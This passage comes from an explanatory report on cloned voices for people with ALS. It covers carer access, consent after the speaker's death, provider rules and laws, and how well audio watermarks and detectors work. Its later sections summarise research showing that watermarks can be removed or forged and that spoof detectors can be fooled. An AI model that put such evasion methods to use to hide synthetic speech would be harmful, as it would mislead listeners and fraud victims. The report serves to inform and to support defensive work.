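Many patients need a carer to set up their device, so the carer often knows the password. ElevenLabs' *Who has access to my voices?* explains that unshared voices are accessible only through the owner's account. That keeps out strangers, but not a carer who is already logged in. Tracing generated speech to the account wouldn't show whether the patient or the carer typed the words.

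TalkLink's guide tells patients to create an API key, a long code that lets their communication software use the clone. Anyone who copies the key may be able to generate speech without logging in, even after the password is changed. When a carer leaves, the patient or someone they trust should delete old keys and create new ones, as well as changing the password.

Carers have good reasons to type for a patient. A tired man may ask his daughter to finish a sentence or to save phrases for the hospital. He should decide what she may do, and she should tell listeners when the words are hers. The cloned voice must not be the only evidence that he approved a payment or medical treatment. A nurse can ask him to confirm with his eyes, and a bank can agree with him in advance on another way to confirm.

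The patient can also lose access to the voice even if no one at home misuses it. The Scott-Morgan Foundation reserves the right to revoke access at any time without notice. ElevenLabs doesn't let customers export their clones, and it blocks professional clones if the account drops below the Creator plan. Patients should keep their own copies of the original recordings and preferably have a second voice that works offline.

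### From diagnosis to loss of speech

Suppose Helen learns that she has ALS after her left hand becomes weak, while her speech is still normal. The table shows the records that she and her speech therapist could keep as the illness progresses, though no provider requires all of them.

| Stage | What Helen decides | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | To build a clone and store it; who may help with it; who should decide if she can't | Live reading; dated video in her own voice; legal document naming a representative |
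| Speech begins to slur | Whether she still wants it, and whether it should sound like her old voice | Therapist's note of her answer |
| Others can't understand her | To start using the clone, and what carers may type | Statement she types herself in front of a witness; list of people with the password or keys |
| Signs of cognitive change | Whether to continue, if she has capacity for this decision | Doctor's note of the questions asked and her answers on two days |
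| She can signal only yes or no | Whether to continue, and any limits | Results of the test questions; her answers to both forms of the question |
| No reliable signal | Nothing new; her representative follows her earlier wishes | Date on which carers stopped generating new speech |

Her husband would have authority as her representative only when she lacked capacity for the decision in question. Until then, he can carry out her instructions, but he can't use her slow typing as a reason to overrule her.

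If Helen first hears about cloning after she has lost her speech, she can't supply the recordings and the video from the first stage. She would need old recordings, preferably including a video that shows her face, along with the ID, the form and the doctor's letter. If her hands are too weak to sign the form, a witness could film her approving it with her eyes, and her husband could sign on her behalf and give his own name.

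## Does consent last after the speaker dies?

Helen's clone would still work after her death. Her husband could log in to her account, type a letter to their daughter and have the clone read it at the daughter's wedding in Helen's voice. Helen agreed to a clone that would say what she typed from day to day, but nobody asked her about this use. The case is a little different if he finds a letter Helen wrote herself, because the words would be hers.

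Eric Dane's family has a clone of this kind. Dane, an American actor known for *Grey's Anatomy* and *Euphoria*, died of ALS on 19 February 2026, aged 53. His widow, Rebecca Gayheart Dane, described the clone in a Variety interview the following month, *Rebecca Gayheart Dane Champions AI Voice Restoration Project That Eric Dane Embraced*. ElevenLabs built the voice from his past recordings, and he heard it a few weeks before he died. Days later the couple played it to their daughters, aged 14 and 16, who "signed off on it". She said she was sad that they never got "to really use it".

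According to ElevenLabs' *Honoring Eric Dane's Legacy at SXSW*, Dane used the company's technology to recreate his voice shortly before he died. That fits the widow's account if it refers to making the clone, but he seems to have had little or no conversation with it. ElevenLabs also writes that his daughters would always be able to hear their father, so the family was probably thinking about the years after his death from the start.

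The most obvious later use of Dane's cloned voice would have been the audiobook of his posthumous memoir, *My Book of Days*, but a human actor narrates it instead. According to POPSTAR!'s *Jacob Elordi to Narrate Audiobook for 'My Book of Days' Memoir* (2026), Elordi, who played Dane's son in *Euphoria*, reads nearly all of it, and the publisher, Maria Shriver, reads an introduction she wrote. Neither that article nor The News International's *Jacob Elordi takes on major role for late 'Euphoria' cast Eric Dane* (2026) gives a reason, and the family may never have considered the clone. ElevenLabs said in March that a film honouring Dane was "being contemplated". His widow now works with the company, and Summers, Dorning and Larson (2026), in *Rebecca Gayheart Dane on caring for her late husband, Eric Dane*, report that she has complex feelings about AI.

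### Permission ends with the speaker

A speaker can reasonably agree to a clone's future sentences if she can hear how others are using it and stop them. A patient who types her own messages has even more control, because she approves every sentence by writing it. The dead can do neither, so on this view their permission ends when they die. Tomasz Hollanek, an ethicist at Cambridge, has similarly argued that nobody can obtain consent from the dead, and that chatbots imitating them can speak in a person's name without that person's approval (Polskie Radio, 2025).

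Under this rule, Helen's husband could not have any letter read in her voice. He could still play the phrases she banked and any speech she generated herself, because she made those while she could still object.

But people give other permissions that outlast them. A book contract survives the author, and an agreement to donate organs after death takes effect only once the donor can no longer withdraw it. Someone who thinks consent ends at death can answer that the donor knows what the surgeon will take, whereas a voice clone can be made to say anything. That is a good reason to keep the permission narrow but not to cancel it altogether, since it does not explain why the clone should not be used to read a letter that Helen wrote and asked to have read.

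Donated voices cause a worse problem. Suppose a woman donates her voice to a brother with ALS and dies before him. If her permission ended when she died, he would have to stop speaking in the voice he uses every day, which she almost certainly would not have wanted.

Someone also has to enforce the rule. The philosophers Carl Öhman and Luciano Floridi compare the data a person leaves behind to a corpse, and argue that companies should treat it as museums are supposed to treat human remains, never merely as a source of profit. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska (2024), in *Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars*, accept much of this but reject the pair's proposed ban on services that "resurrect" relatives and friends. They think the ban is unworkable, partly because a company would struggle to verify that the dead person had consented. That objection is strong for a cheap app with thousands of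 anonymous customers, but weaker for a company that already reviews passports and doctors' letters, as ElevenLabs does for patients who cannot speak, because a reviewer could also read a signed statement about use after death.

### Control passes to the heirs

If permission lapses at death and nobody inherits control of the voice, no one may be entitled to object when a stranger copies it from an old recording. Heirs who inherit control can refuse, set conditions and go to court. They usually knew the speaker and are the people most likely to be hurt if a stranger misuses the voice.

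Film and television companies already deal with heirs. Netflix worked with ElevenLabs and Gene Wilder's estate to recreate the voice of Wilder, who died in 2016, for a reality show based on Willy Wonka (Prada, 2026, *Netflix Is Using AI to Recreate Gene Wilder's Voice*). Terms.Law describes an ElevenLabs marketplace of licensed celebrity voices, including that of the writer Maya Angelou, who died in 2014. Customers may use these voices within agreed limits but may not make their own clones of the celebrities' voices.

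Val Kilmer's heirs had better evidence of what he wanted than Wilder's did. Kilmer accepted a role in the film *As Deep as the Grave* but was too ill to shoot it, and he died in 2025. The producers are now using generative AI to create his performance and plan to release the film in 2027. They say that his estate approved the project, received payment and supplied materials, according to ABC News' *AI-generated Val Kilmer featured in new clip for upcoming film* (2026). Kilmer had at least agreed to be in that film, though as an actor, while Wilder cannot have had a view on a show that Netflix made a decade after his death.

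Payment is also the main objection, because an heir may earn money by saying yes. Affection can mislead heirs too. In the tongue-cancer study described earlier, relatives were keener on the clones than the patients were. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska invented a scenario of how this might go wrong. Bianca, who misses her late grandmother Laura, uploads Laura's text and voice messages to an app that builds a chatbot from them. She can't afford the subscription, so she accepts the free version with advertisements. While she is cooking her grandmother's carbonara, the chatbot, in Laura's accent, recommends ordering one from a delivery company instead. Bianca feels she has disrespected Laura. She discovers that she can delete her own account but not the chatbot.

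Relatives also disagree with each other, or with the company, about what they allowed. *An Actor Died. Months Later... His Voice Came Back* (Elmarhar, 2026) recounts how the voice of Alain Dorval, the French actor who dubbed Sylvester Stallone for decades, returned after his death. ElevenLabs announced in January 2025 that its version of Dorval's voice would dub a new Stallone film. His daughter, the politician Aurore Bergé, objected publicly, saying that she and her mother had agreed only to a test and that nothing was to be released without their approval. Asking the heirs was not enough, because they and the company understood the agreement differently.

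In a documentary about the chef and writer Anthony Bourdain, director Morgan Neville had an AI version of Bourdain's voice read three lines that Bourdain had written. Neville said that he had checked with Bourdain's widow and literary executor. Ottavia Busia, Bourdain's estranged wife, then denied that she was the one who had approved it. The film also did not tell viewers that the voice was synthetic. *Whose voice is a documentary asking us to hear?* (2026) treats these as separate problems, since neither a family's permission nor disclosure to the audience makes up for the lack of the other.

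Helen's husband would probably get his way under this rule, whichever letter he chose. A rule about ownership also wouldn't help the daughter if she would rather not hear her dead mother's voice at her wedding.

### The speaker's instructions bind

Helen could settle most of this herself by writing that the clone may be used to read letters she wrote but not to say anything new, and that her husband must delete it a year after her death. The legal scholar Edina Harbinja, whom Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska quote, uses the term "post-mortem privacy" for a person's right to control what happens to their reputation, dignity, secrets and memory after death. Wills already give people similar control over their money.

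Whether the dead have dignity to protect is disputed, and Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska acknowledge that critics find the concept too vague to be useful. Even if they have none, honouring people's instructions after they die makes it safer for living patients to agree to voice banking, a decision they often face soon after a frightening diagnosis. A patient who fears that her family will go on using her voice after her death may decide not to record it, and then lose the use of it in her lifetime as well.

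The obvious weakness of relying on a speaker's instructions is that most people leave none. The fictional Laura died before these services were widely known, so she could not have left any. Even a careful patient will miss something. For example, "My family may use my voice for personal purposes" could cover both a bedtime story for a grandchild and an angry message to a son-in-law. The person who interprets the wording may also be the one who wants the clone to speak.

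A dead person's instructions can also burden the living. In another of Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska's scenarios, Henry, who is 67 and in palliative care, secretly builds a chatbot of himself for his children and grandchildren. After the funeral, his son ignores the invitation to use it and gets a stream of reminders, some written by the chatbot. His daughter finds the chatbot comforting at first and then exhausting. The company refuses her request to switch it off because Henry had prepaid for twenty years and the contract was with him.

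Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska therefore recommend mutual consent, meaning that both the person imitated and the intended listeners must agree, and the listeners can stop at any time. They would also restrict these services to adults, because the effects on grieving children are unknown. Dane's daughters had heard the voice and approved of it while he was alive, which meets part of the consent standard. His clone is also much simpler than Henry's chatbot, which composes its own messages, whereas the clone speaks only when someone types.

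The table shows how the three rules would apply to Helen.

| Request after her death | Permission ends | Heirs decide | Her instructions decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play a phrase she generated herself | Yes | If they agree | Yes, unless she objected |
| Read a letter she wrote | No | If they agree | If she allowed it |
| Read a letter her husband wrote | No | If they agree | Only if she let others write for her |
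| Use the voice in an advertisement | No | If they agree | Only if she allowed it |

If she left instructions, they should come first. Her heirs should be able to refuse uses she permitted, but not to permit uses she ruled out. The decision is harder if she left none. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska suggest that companies ask relatives questions such as whether they had ever talked with the person about how they wanted to be remembered. This makes relatives think, but it does not verify their answers. Helen's agreement to a communication aid is weak evidence that she wanted other people to write words for her voice to speak. Her husband loses little by reading his own letter in his own voice instead of hers. There is a much stronger case for using her voice to read a letter she wrote to be read aloud, because she chose the words and the occasion and only the sound is new.

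If the clone reads the letter, somebody should first tell the guests that Helen wrote it and that software generated the reading. According to the article on documentaries, short clips lose this kind of explanation when people share them. A wedding video posted online could easily convince a distant cousin that Helen had recorded a message before she died, so the explanation is best spoken at the start of the recording.

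### What the providers' rules cover

Some companies have rules about cloning a dead person's voice. Vois, a small provider, bans it without the estate's consent. Velluto's *Voice Cloning Consent Policy* requires the customer to tick a box declaring, among other things, that if the voice belongs to a dead person, the estate has authorised the clone. Velluto stores the exact wording with the customer's account. This is again self-attestation, but the customer attests to the estate's consent instead of the speaker's.

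ElevenLabs' rules for professional voice clones exclude dead people because the speaker must either read a sentence aloud or sign a form instead. A widow with a two-minute video of her late spouse could probably still make an instant clone, which requires only a statement from her.

Helen, by contrast, made her clone before she died. None of the ElevenLabs rules described earlier covers the owner's death, so her family would have to work out the answers from rules meant for living customers.

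| After the owner's death | Closest existing rule at ElevenLabs | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Who may log in? | Only the owner's account can reach an unshared voice | Whether an heir may take over the account |
| Is the clone deleted? | Raw recordings go after three years of inactivity; models derived from them remain | Whether a death triggers deletion, and on whose request |
| What if payments stop? | The company blocks professional clones below the Creator plan | How long a blocked clone can still be recovered |
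| What if the licence was free? | Patients get five years, which can be extended | Whether the family may keep it once the patient has died |

In practice, whoever knows the password decides. According to Terms.Law, customers can ask ElevenLabs to delete their data, but the company may be unable to fully reverse the training of models that have already learned from it. The limit on commercial use is clearer. In the European Economic Area, ElevenLabs' *Terms of Service (EEA)* restrict free users to non-commercial purposes, so a family with a free account could not use it to sell an audiobook.

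A voice clone that runs offline, such as one bought outright from Acapela, does not need a subscription. It may stay on a tablet for years, and a relative might sell or give away the tablet, forgetting that the voice is on it.

A donor's death can require faster action than a patient's. If a woman shares a copy of her voice with her brother and her bank card stops working after she dies, her account could be downgraded to a plan that doesn't allow sharing, and he could lose the voice within weeks. They can prevent this by keeping copies of her recordings, having her write down that he may go on using the voice, and making a second version in an account he controls.

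An idle clone is also a risk to the family. Anyone with the login could use it to call a bank or an elderly friend who has not yet heard of the death. Closing the account ends that risk without taking away anyone's means of speaking, as deleting a living patient's clone would. Families can save the audio the person generated with the clone as a keepsake. They can also keep the original recordings, which would allow a new clone if they later decide the speaker would have wanted one.

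Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska recommend that companies selling simulations of the dead adopt what they call retirement procedures. A company would shut down a simulation when the person who supplied the data asks, or automatically after a period without use. They cite Google's policy of deleting accounts after at least two years of inactivity, but don't settle on a period for simulations. Two years might be too short for a voice clone if a family plays a dead father's voice only at weddings, and an emailed warning would be little use if it went to his own inbox.

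The company may also fail before the family is ready. StoryFile films people answering questions about their lives, and its software later picks the clips that fit what a relative asks. It filed in 2024 for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating while it reorganises its debts. StoryFile said it was building a way for families to keep the materials if it closed. A customer who gets the video files back has most of what matters, because the answers are genuine recordings. If a provider closes with a voice clone on its servers, the customer may get back only the recordings used to make it. ElevenLabs does not let customers export their clones, so its customers' families can rely only on the original recordings.

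Fortune (2024) describes two much cheaper products in the same market. Project December charges $10 to simulate a text conversation with a person whom the customer describes in a questionnaire, and Seance AI adds a recreated voice for a $10 fee. Customers paying that little have no particular reason to expect the service to exist in twenty years. If a provider goes bankrupt, a buyer might also pay for its recordings or voice models, so a patient choosing a provider should ask whether it could transfer her voice to a new owner.

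### Laws that outlast the speaker

American state law mostly follows the heirs' model, and mostly covers people whose voices are worth money. When California legislators were considering a change to the law, the Civil Code already gave the heirs of a "deceased personality" control over the use of the person's voice and likeness in goods and advertising for 70 years after death. A deceased personality is someone whose name, voice or likeness had commercial value at death or because of it. State Senate Judiciary Committee staff explained that the law exempted plays, books, films and similar works, so a studio could put a dead actor's synthetic voice in a film without the heirs' permission.

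The change came with the California Legislature's *AB-1836 Use of likeness* (2024), which the governor approved on 17 September 2024. According to Fenwick's *California's New AI Laws Limit Uses of Digital Likeness*, it closes this gap by requiring permission before anyone puts a digital replica (a realistic computer-made copy) of such a person's voice or appearance into a film, programme or sound recording. People who break the rule owe at least $10,000. The law makes exceptions for uses such as news, criticism, satire and some documentary work, so a film like Neville's might still be exempt, depending on whether the replica gave viewers a false impression that it was genuine.

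New York has regulated replicas of dead performers since May 2021, but the original law let producers avoid liability by including a conspicuous disclaimer. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a broader version on 11 December 2025, which took effect immediately. According to Katten's *Fashion and entertainment professionals take note*, producers now need prior consent from the heirs to use a replica in an audiovisual work, a sound recording or a live musical performance. The amendment also redefined a digital replica as a highly realistic computer-generated performance that is readily identifiable as the person.

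Law firms describe the people covered slightly differently. Katten refers to deceased personalities in general, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York State of Mind* (2026) and MSK connect the replica rules to performers. Skadden's *Two Newly Enacted New York Laws Will Regulate Certain AI-Generated Images* (2026) defines both terms. A deceased performer regularly acted, sang, danced or played an instrument for a living. A deceased personality must have commercial value, as in California, and must have been living permanently in New York at death. Dane's profession would meet the performer test. Helen would meet neither test unless her death made her voice valuable, for example through a famous film about her illness.

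Tennessee, Denmark and the US Congress have taken a wider approach that includes ordinary people, but the length of protection after death varies a great deal. A later section covers what their texts require for the living.

| Law or bill | Whose voice it protects after death | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| California | People whose voice or likeness had commercial value | 70 years |
| New York | People with commercial value; for replicas, working performers | 40 years |
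| Tennessee | Everyone | 10 years, and longer while heirs keep using it commercially |
| Denmark, 2025 draft | Everyone, with a separate rule for performers | 50 years |
| NO FAKES bill, 2025 version | Everyone | 10 years, renewable in five-year steps while in public use, up to 70 |
| EU data protection regulation | Nobody | None, but member states may add their own rules |

Tennessee's rule and the NO FAKES bill both let a family control a dead relative's voice for longer if the voice is used commercially. A singer's estate that keeps licensing recordings can extend its control for decades. If nobody has used the voice commercially, the family's right can end twelve years after the death in Tennessee and would expire after ten under the bill. A widow who kept her husband's voice private out of respect would lose control sooner than one who licensed it to advertisers. Denmark's draft gives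 everyone the same 50 years.

These laws would do little about the letter. They are written mainly to stop outsiders from publishing or selling a dead person's voice, and Helen's husband is likely to be one of the heirs whose permission they require. A private reading at a wedding is also very different from the films, recordings and advertisements the laws were designed for. A daughter who objected would have to rely on her father's good sense, or on any written instructions Helen had left.

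Europe's data protection regulation gives living people rights over recordings of their voice, including a right to have them erased in many circumstances. Its preamble excludes the dead and leaves them to national law. Denmark extends data protection for ten years after death. France lets people leave instructions for keeping, erasing and passing on their personal data after they die, and name somebody to carry them out. If they name nobody, their heirs can mainly close accounts and obtain what they need to settle the estate. French law is closer to what Helen needs than the American laws are, and it protects a retired teacher on the same terms as a film star. But it governs data held by companies and other organisations, so it would not cover a clone on the family's own tablet.

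## Do watermarks and protective noise work on speech?

Anyone can copy a recording of a cloned voice, and the copy carries no obvious sign of who made it. A watermark is an inaudible signal that the generator adds to the sound to carry some of that information, and software can later recognise it. Some large companies already watermark speech. The better watermarks survive ordinary compression well, but they often fail against newer kinds of processing and against people who set out to remove them. Speakers can also add protective noise to their own recordings before publishing them, hoping that cloning software will then produce the wrong voice, but this has worked less well than watermarking.

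### How a mark gets into speech

Tests of other systems often use AudioSeal, which researchers at Meta released in 2024, as a point of comparison. *Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking* (2024) describes its two neural networks. The embedder takes finished speech and computes a faint signal to add to it. The detector estimates, moment by moment, whether a recording contains that signal, so it can pick out a few synthetic words inside a longer genuine recording.

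Engineers train the two networks together. The embedder marks a clip, software damages the clip as ordinary use might (by adding noise, filtering it or compressing it to MP3), and the detector tries to find what is left of the mark. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the detector's mistakes. It also penalises the embedder for audible changes, using a model of auditory masking, the tendency of a loud sound to hide a quieter one close to it. The embedder therefore learns to place the mark where the speech covers it. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) reports that the speech had, on average, roughly 500 times the power of AudioSeal's mark.

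AudioSeal is free, and any developer can add it to a speech generator. Resemble AI, one of the cloning companies that Consumer Reports tested, has its own watermark, PerTh, which can be detected but carries no message. According to *The Watermark Shortcut* (2026), Resemble puts PerTh in every clip from Chatterbox, its open-source speech model.

Google's watermark, SynthID, also exists for images, video and text. In audio, Google puts it in the waveform rather than in the file's metadata (PPC Land). ElevenLabs has adopted it too. *Detecting audio generated by ElevenLabs with SynthID*, by Fletcher, says the company started with text-to-speech by free users and planned to cover all its audio within weeks. Fletcher reports that the company's benchmarks found a high detection rate and few false alarms, but gives no figures. InfoQ (2026) also lists Nvidia, OpenAI and the Korean company Kakao as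 adopters, though not all of them necessarily mark speech. Nvidia's plan concerns its Cosmos models, which generate video.

### Missed marks and false alarms

AudioSeal's watermark can carry a 16-bit message. Suppose a provider always embeds the same message, and the detector checks a clip by reading 16 bits from it and comparing them with that message. If the bits read from an unmarked clip are random, so that all 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible messages are equally likely, about one unmarked clip in 65,536 will match by chance.

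Compression may flip a bit or two of a genuine mark, so the provider might accept clips with up to two wrong bits. One bit can be wrong in 16 ways and two bits in 16 × 15 / 2 = 120 ways. Now 1 + 16 + 120 = 137 messages count as a match, and the chance of a false alarm rises to 137 in 65,536, or about 0.2%. In general, if a detector requires at least k matching bits out of n, the chance that an unmarked clip passes is

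P = [C(n, k) + C(n, k+1) + … + C(n, n)] / 2ⁿ

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i bits from n. The table shows what the provider gains by being lenient, assuming that processing flips each bit of a real mark with a probability of 5%.

| Wrong bits allowed | Unmarked clips that match by chance | False alarms per million unmarked clips | Marked clips found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 65,536 | 15 | 44% |
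| 1 | 17 in 65,536 | 259 | 81% |
| 2 | 137 in 65,536 | 2,090 | 96% |
| 3 | 697 in 65,536 | 10,635 | 99% |

A platform that screens millions of uploads could not accept the last row, but an investigator examining a single voicemail might. Longer messages make the choice easier. SilentCipher, a research system, uses 40 bits, so a detector can tolerate five wrong bits and still expect fewer than one chance match in a million. But a longer message means hiding more information in the same speech. Short messages also have few possible values. Kazempourradi and colleagues gave 200 recordings random 16-bit keys, and two recordings got the same key, so a company with millions of customers could not use such a mark to identify each of them.

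The expected false-alarm rate holds only if unmarked speech decodes to random bits. *Tokens Change, Structure Endures* (Lee, Jeong and Liu, 2026) reports a test of a published watermark at a setting that should have given 1% false alarms. The watermark flagged almost all the unmarked speech from one dialogue model, and its developers confirmed the result.

A detector's false alarm rate therefore has to be measured on many real recordings. Kazempourradi and colleagues had no false alarms from AudioSeal on 46 unmarked clips, which is still compatible with a true rate as high as 7.7%. They would have needed 3,688 clips without a false alarm to show that the rate was below one in a thousand. The open version of PerTh flagged 4.3% of unmarked audio in the same test, though all its false alarms came from two clips.

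### Compression, phone calls and loudspeakers

Watermarks mostly survive ordinary audio compression. After MP3 compression at a common setting, Kazempourradi and colleagues recovered 99.7% of AudioSeal's bits and all the bits from WavMark, another research system. Detection of PerTh fell to 83% in the worst group of clips.

Traditional phone lines carry only frequencies below about 4,000 hertz. When the same team cut clips down to that range, AudioSeal's standard version kept 99.9% of its bits, while the streaming version kept 50.5%, which is no better than guessing. The standard version puts most of its mark below 2,000 hertz, and the streaming version puts most of its mark between about 4,000 and 6,000 hertz, which phone lines don't carry. A developer who chose the streaming version would have a mark that worked on podcasts but couldn't be read in scam calls. The test didn't include the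 background noise and extra compression of real calls.

Two projects designed watermarks specifically for calls. *Ultrasound Watermark* (2026) reports a detector that found 93% of marked speech in clean conditions, with a 1% false alarm rate. The detector coped with common distortions, but heavy call compression weakened it substantially. *CallShield* (2026) authenticates the caller by hiding 16 bits in live speech. In simulated phone conditions, it recovered them accurately even at its weakest setting. Stronger marks helped little and made the speech slightly less natural. Because the mark identifies the honest caller, *CallShield* doesn't rely on a fraudster's software to label its own output, but the daughter's phone and the mother's phone would both need it.

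Playing a clip through a loudspeaker and recording it again damages a watermark much more. People do this innocently, for example when they play a voicemail to a police officer who films it on a phone. Wen, Innuganti and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, played marked clips from a laptop and recorded them from half a metre, 2.5 metres and 5 metres away. The bits recovered from seven of the nine systems, including AudioSeal, were nearly random. WavMark and a system called Timbre did well at half a metre, but at the longer distances most systems recovered fewer than 60% of their bits, when guessing would recover 50%. The team used only five clips per system, so the figures are rough, but a drop from nearly perfect to nearly random is large enough to show up in a small sample.

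Wen and colleagues tried 22 kinds of distortion in all, in 109 settings. No system survived every kind.

### Neural codecs

A neural codec turns speech into compact codes and rebuilds the sound from them, much as the decoder in ZONOS3-Mini does. The rebuilt speech can sound almost the same, but the decoder has generated much of the fine detail itself, and most watermarks are in that detail.

O'Reilly, Pardo and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Audio Watermarks are Shallow*, measured the effect on 200 watermarked five-second clips. The table gives the share of watermarks each detector found when set to allow 1% false alarms. The last column covers the four codecs that compressed speech the most.

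| Watermark | After MP3 | After Opus, common in internet calls | After four low-bitrate neural codecs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AudioSeal | 100% | 100% | 0–1% |
| WavMark | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Timbre | 100% | 100% | 1–6% |
| MaskMark | 100% | 100% | 3–7% |
| Collaborative | 64% | 79% | 2–44% |

O'Reilly and colleagues slightly overstate the damage when they conclude that such codecs bring detection close to zero for every system, because the Collaborative mark survived three of the four codecs in 37% to 44% of clips. Those rates are still too low for anyone who needs a reliable answer. Milder neural codecs did less damage. AudioSeal's detector still found every mark after three of them, perhaps because its training had included one such codec. In *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (2026), the same detector found 55% to 91% of marks after one codec, depending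 on the setting, and none after another.

If a messaging service adopted a low-bitrate neural codec to save data, it could erase the watermarks from every voice message it carried, without anyone intending harm.

Chernin and Fetaya (2026) have since tried to make a watermark that survives neural codecs by including them among the training distortions in *CRAW*, and they report better robustness than any earlier system. Lee and colleagues then found that a few passes through the Mimi codec removed CRAW's watermark too. Training on one codec doesn't guarantee robustness to another, and *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking* (2026) shows that the choice of training codecs matters a good deal. Its best results on unfamiliar codecs came from training on two very efficient ones together.

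Lee and colleagues instead write the mark while the model is generating speech. When the model chooses the codes for a moment of sound, several choices would often sound fine. They use a secret key to nudge the model towards some of them, and a detector with the key can spot the pattern. But turning the sound back into codes changes many of them, usually into others that sound alike. The team counted these substitutions and designed the nudges so that codes which replace each other count nearly the same.

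One watermark detector still found the mark in 80.7% of 600 spoken answers after the audio had passed through the model's own codec eight times, at a setting meant to give 1% false alarms. The detection rate for an earlier method of the same general kind was 8.3%. The two marks had about the same effect on speech quality. On two text-to-speech models, the new mark's detection rates were 84.7% and 99.8%. This is the most encouraging result so far, but only the company that runs the model can add such a mark, and it can't be added to an existing recording.

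### Removing a mark on purpose, and forging one

Watermarks fare worse when someone sets out to remove them. *ScrambleMark* (2026) reports an attack that needs no access to the detector. Averaged over 15 runs, it defeated SynthID in 90% of cases and Resemble's mark in 98%, and its success rates against seven academic systems ranged from 87% to 100%. The altered speech scored 0.89 to 0.92 on an intelligibility scale with a maximum of 1, but that scale doesn't measure whether the voice still resembled its owner. The result doesn't contradict ElevenLabs, which claims only that its marks survive cropping, compression, speed changes and other common handling.

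Wen and colleagues point out that once an attack works against a watermark, every clip that already carries it stays vulnerable. The provider can't repair the mark in those clips.

Weak watermarks can still catch careless people, such as fraudsters who use a commercial service and don't try to remove the mark. O'Reilly and colleagues accept this argument and write that their results do not make watermarks useless.

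People can also forge watermarks to discredit genuine recordings. Anyone can run AudioSeal's embedder on a genuine clip, so finding its mark doesn't prove that a machine made the speech. A politician caught on tape could use this to claim the tape is synthetic. *Yours or Mine?* (2025) reports replacing existing marks with new ones in nearly 100% of attempts, which would point an investigator to the wrong source. Fletcher writes that nobody can copy ElevenLabs' marks onto audio the company did not generate. If that is right, a positive result from its detector is much stronger evidence than one from an open system.

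Watermarks can also mislead spoof detectors, which the next section covers. *The Watermark Shortcut* trained detectors on data in which the fakes carried watermarks, and the detectors learned to treat the watermark as the sign of a fake. Adding it to a real voice made them classify that voice as synthetic, and removing it from a fake made the fake more likely to pass as real. Detectors trained on unwatermarked data resisted both attacks. Chatterbox watermarks everything it produces, so a developer who trains a detector on fakes collected from the internet could introduce this flaw by accident.

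### What even an indestructible mark would miss

A watermark works only if the generator adds it. A fraudster can choose an open model that adds no watermark, or delete the watermarking step from one that does, just as they can delete a consent check. A clean result therefore means only that the detector found no watermark it was built to detect, and the speech may still be AI-generated.

A watermark also helps only if someone runs the detector. Google's SynthID Detector, at first limited to journalists and other testers, is now open to everyone. It recognises marks from Google and from partners including OpenAI, Nvidia, Kakao and soon Apple. According to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*, people can also upload a clip to Gemini, Google's assistant, and ask about it. ElevenLabs runs a separate public page for its own audio. Someone who doesn't know where a suspicious clip came from may have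 to try several tools. *VoxWatermark* (2026) introduces a benchmark for detecting marks when the examiner doesn't know which method produced them. Victims of a live call, such as Deborah Del Mastro, usually have no clip to check.

Some invented numbers show how these conditions combine. Suppose 60% of cloned scam calls come from services that add a watermark, the mark survives the phone line 70% of the time, and one victim in ten checks for it. The mark then exposes 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 4.2% of the calls. A mark that always survived the phone line would expose only 6%. Having every phone check every call automatically would expose 42% with the original mark, but the software would have to listen to everyone's calls.

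Finally, a watermark shows where speech came from, but not whether the speaker agreed to have their voice copied. A spoof detector's verdict has the same limit. A watermark can still help indirectly if it leads the company to the account that made the clip, because staff can then look up which consent check that customer passed.

### Signed metadata and providers' own detectors

Signed metadata can hold much more than a watermark. The main standard, C2PA, attaches a record of a file's origin and edits, and a cryptographic signature ties that record to the file's exact contents. Anyone can then check who signed the record and whether the file has changed since.

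The signature matches only the file's exact contents, so it is no longer valid if a platform compresses the file again. Many upload systems also discard the record. A phone call transmits sound rather than files, so the record never reaches the listener.

C2PA therefore lets a watermark act as a pointer. The mark survives the upload, and software uses the key inside it to find the original record in a database. In September 2026 the standard's list of approved methods held 44 watermarks and nine fingerprints, which are summaries that software computes from the sound and looks up in a registry. Fletcher writes that ElevenLabs, which already uses C2PA records, would like SynthID on that list for audio. InfoQ reports that OpenAI similarly combines metadata, which gives detail, with a watermark, which remains when the metadata is lost.

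Fingerprints need no change to the audio, and in tests by Kazempourradi and colleagues they identified more of the altered copies than AudioSeal did. The provider would have to keep a fingerprint of every sentence its customers generate, and the risk of matching the wrong clip rises as the registry grows. ElevenLabs also has an older classifier that judges whether speech came from its models without needing a watermark.

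| Evidence | Where it sits | How it usually fails | What a positive result shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | In the sound | Neural codecs, re-recording or deliberate removal | A generator that uses this mark probably made the clip, unless somebody forged it |
| Signed metadata | In the file | Uploading, converting or playing it down a phone line | Who signed the file, and what they recorded about it |
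| Fingerprint | In the provider's registry | The clip is missing from the registry or resembles another | The clip matches one the provider has on record |
| Provider's classifier | Nowhere; software judges the sound | Speech from other companies' models | The clip resembles the provider's output |

All four depend on a provider that wants its speech to be traceable.

### Marking or disturbing one's own recordings

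Speakers can also treat their own recordings before posting them. One option is to watermark the recordings in the hope that any clone made from them inherits the mark, a property researchers call radioactivity. If that happened, a speaker who had never allowed cloning could point to the mark in the clone as evidence that it was made from their recordings.

Wen and colleagues found that instant clones do not inherit the mark. When they used marked speech as the reference, the new speech gave random bits for every system. When they trained models further on the marked recordings, as a company does for a professional clone, only Timbre's mark came through, with about 100% accuracy. *LambdaMark* (2026) attributes the general failure to making marks inaudible. A model can learn a voice without reproducing faint residue hidden under louder sounds, so the paper proposes altering broader qualities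 of the speech instead.

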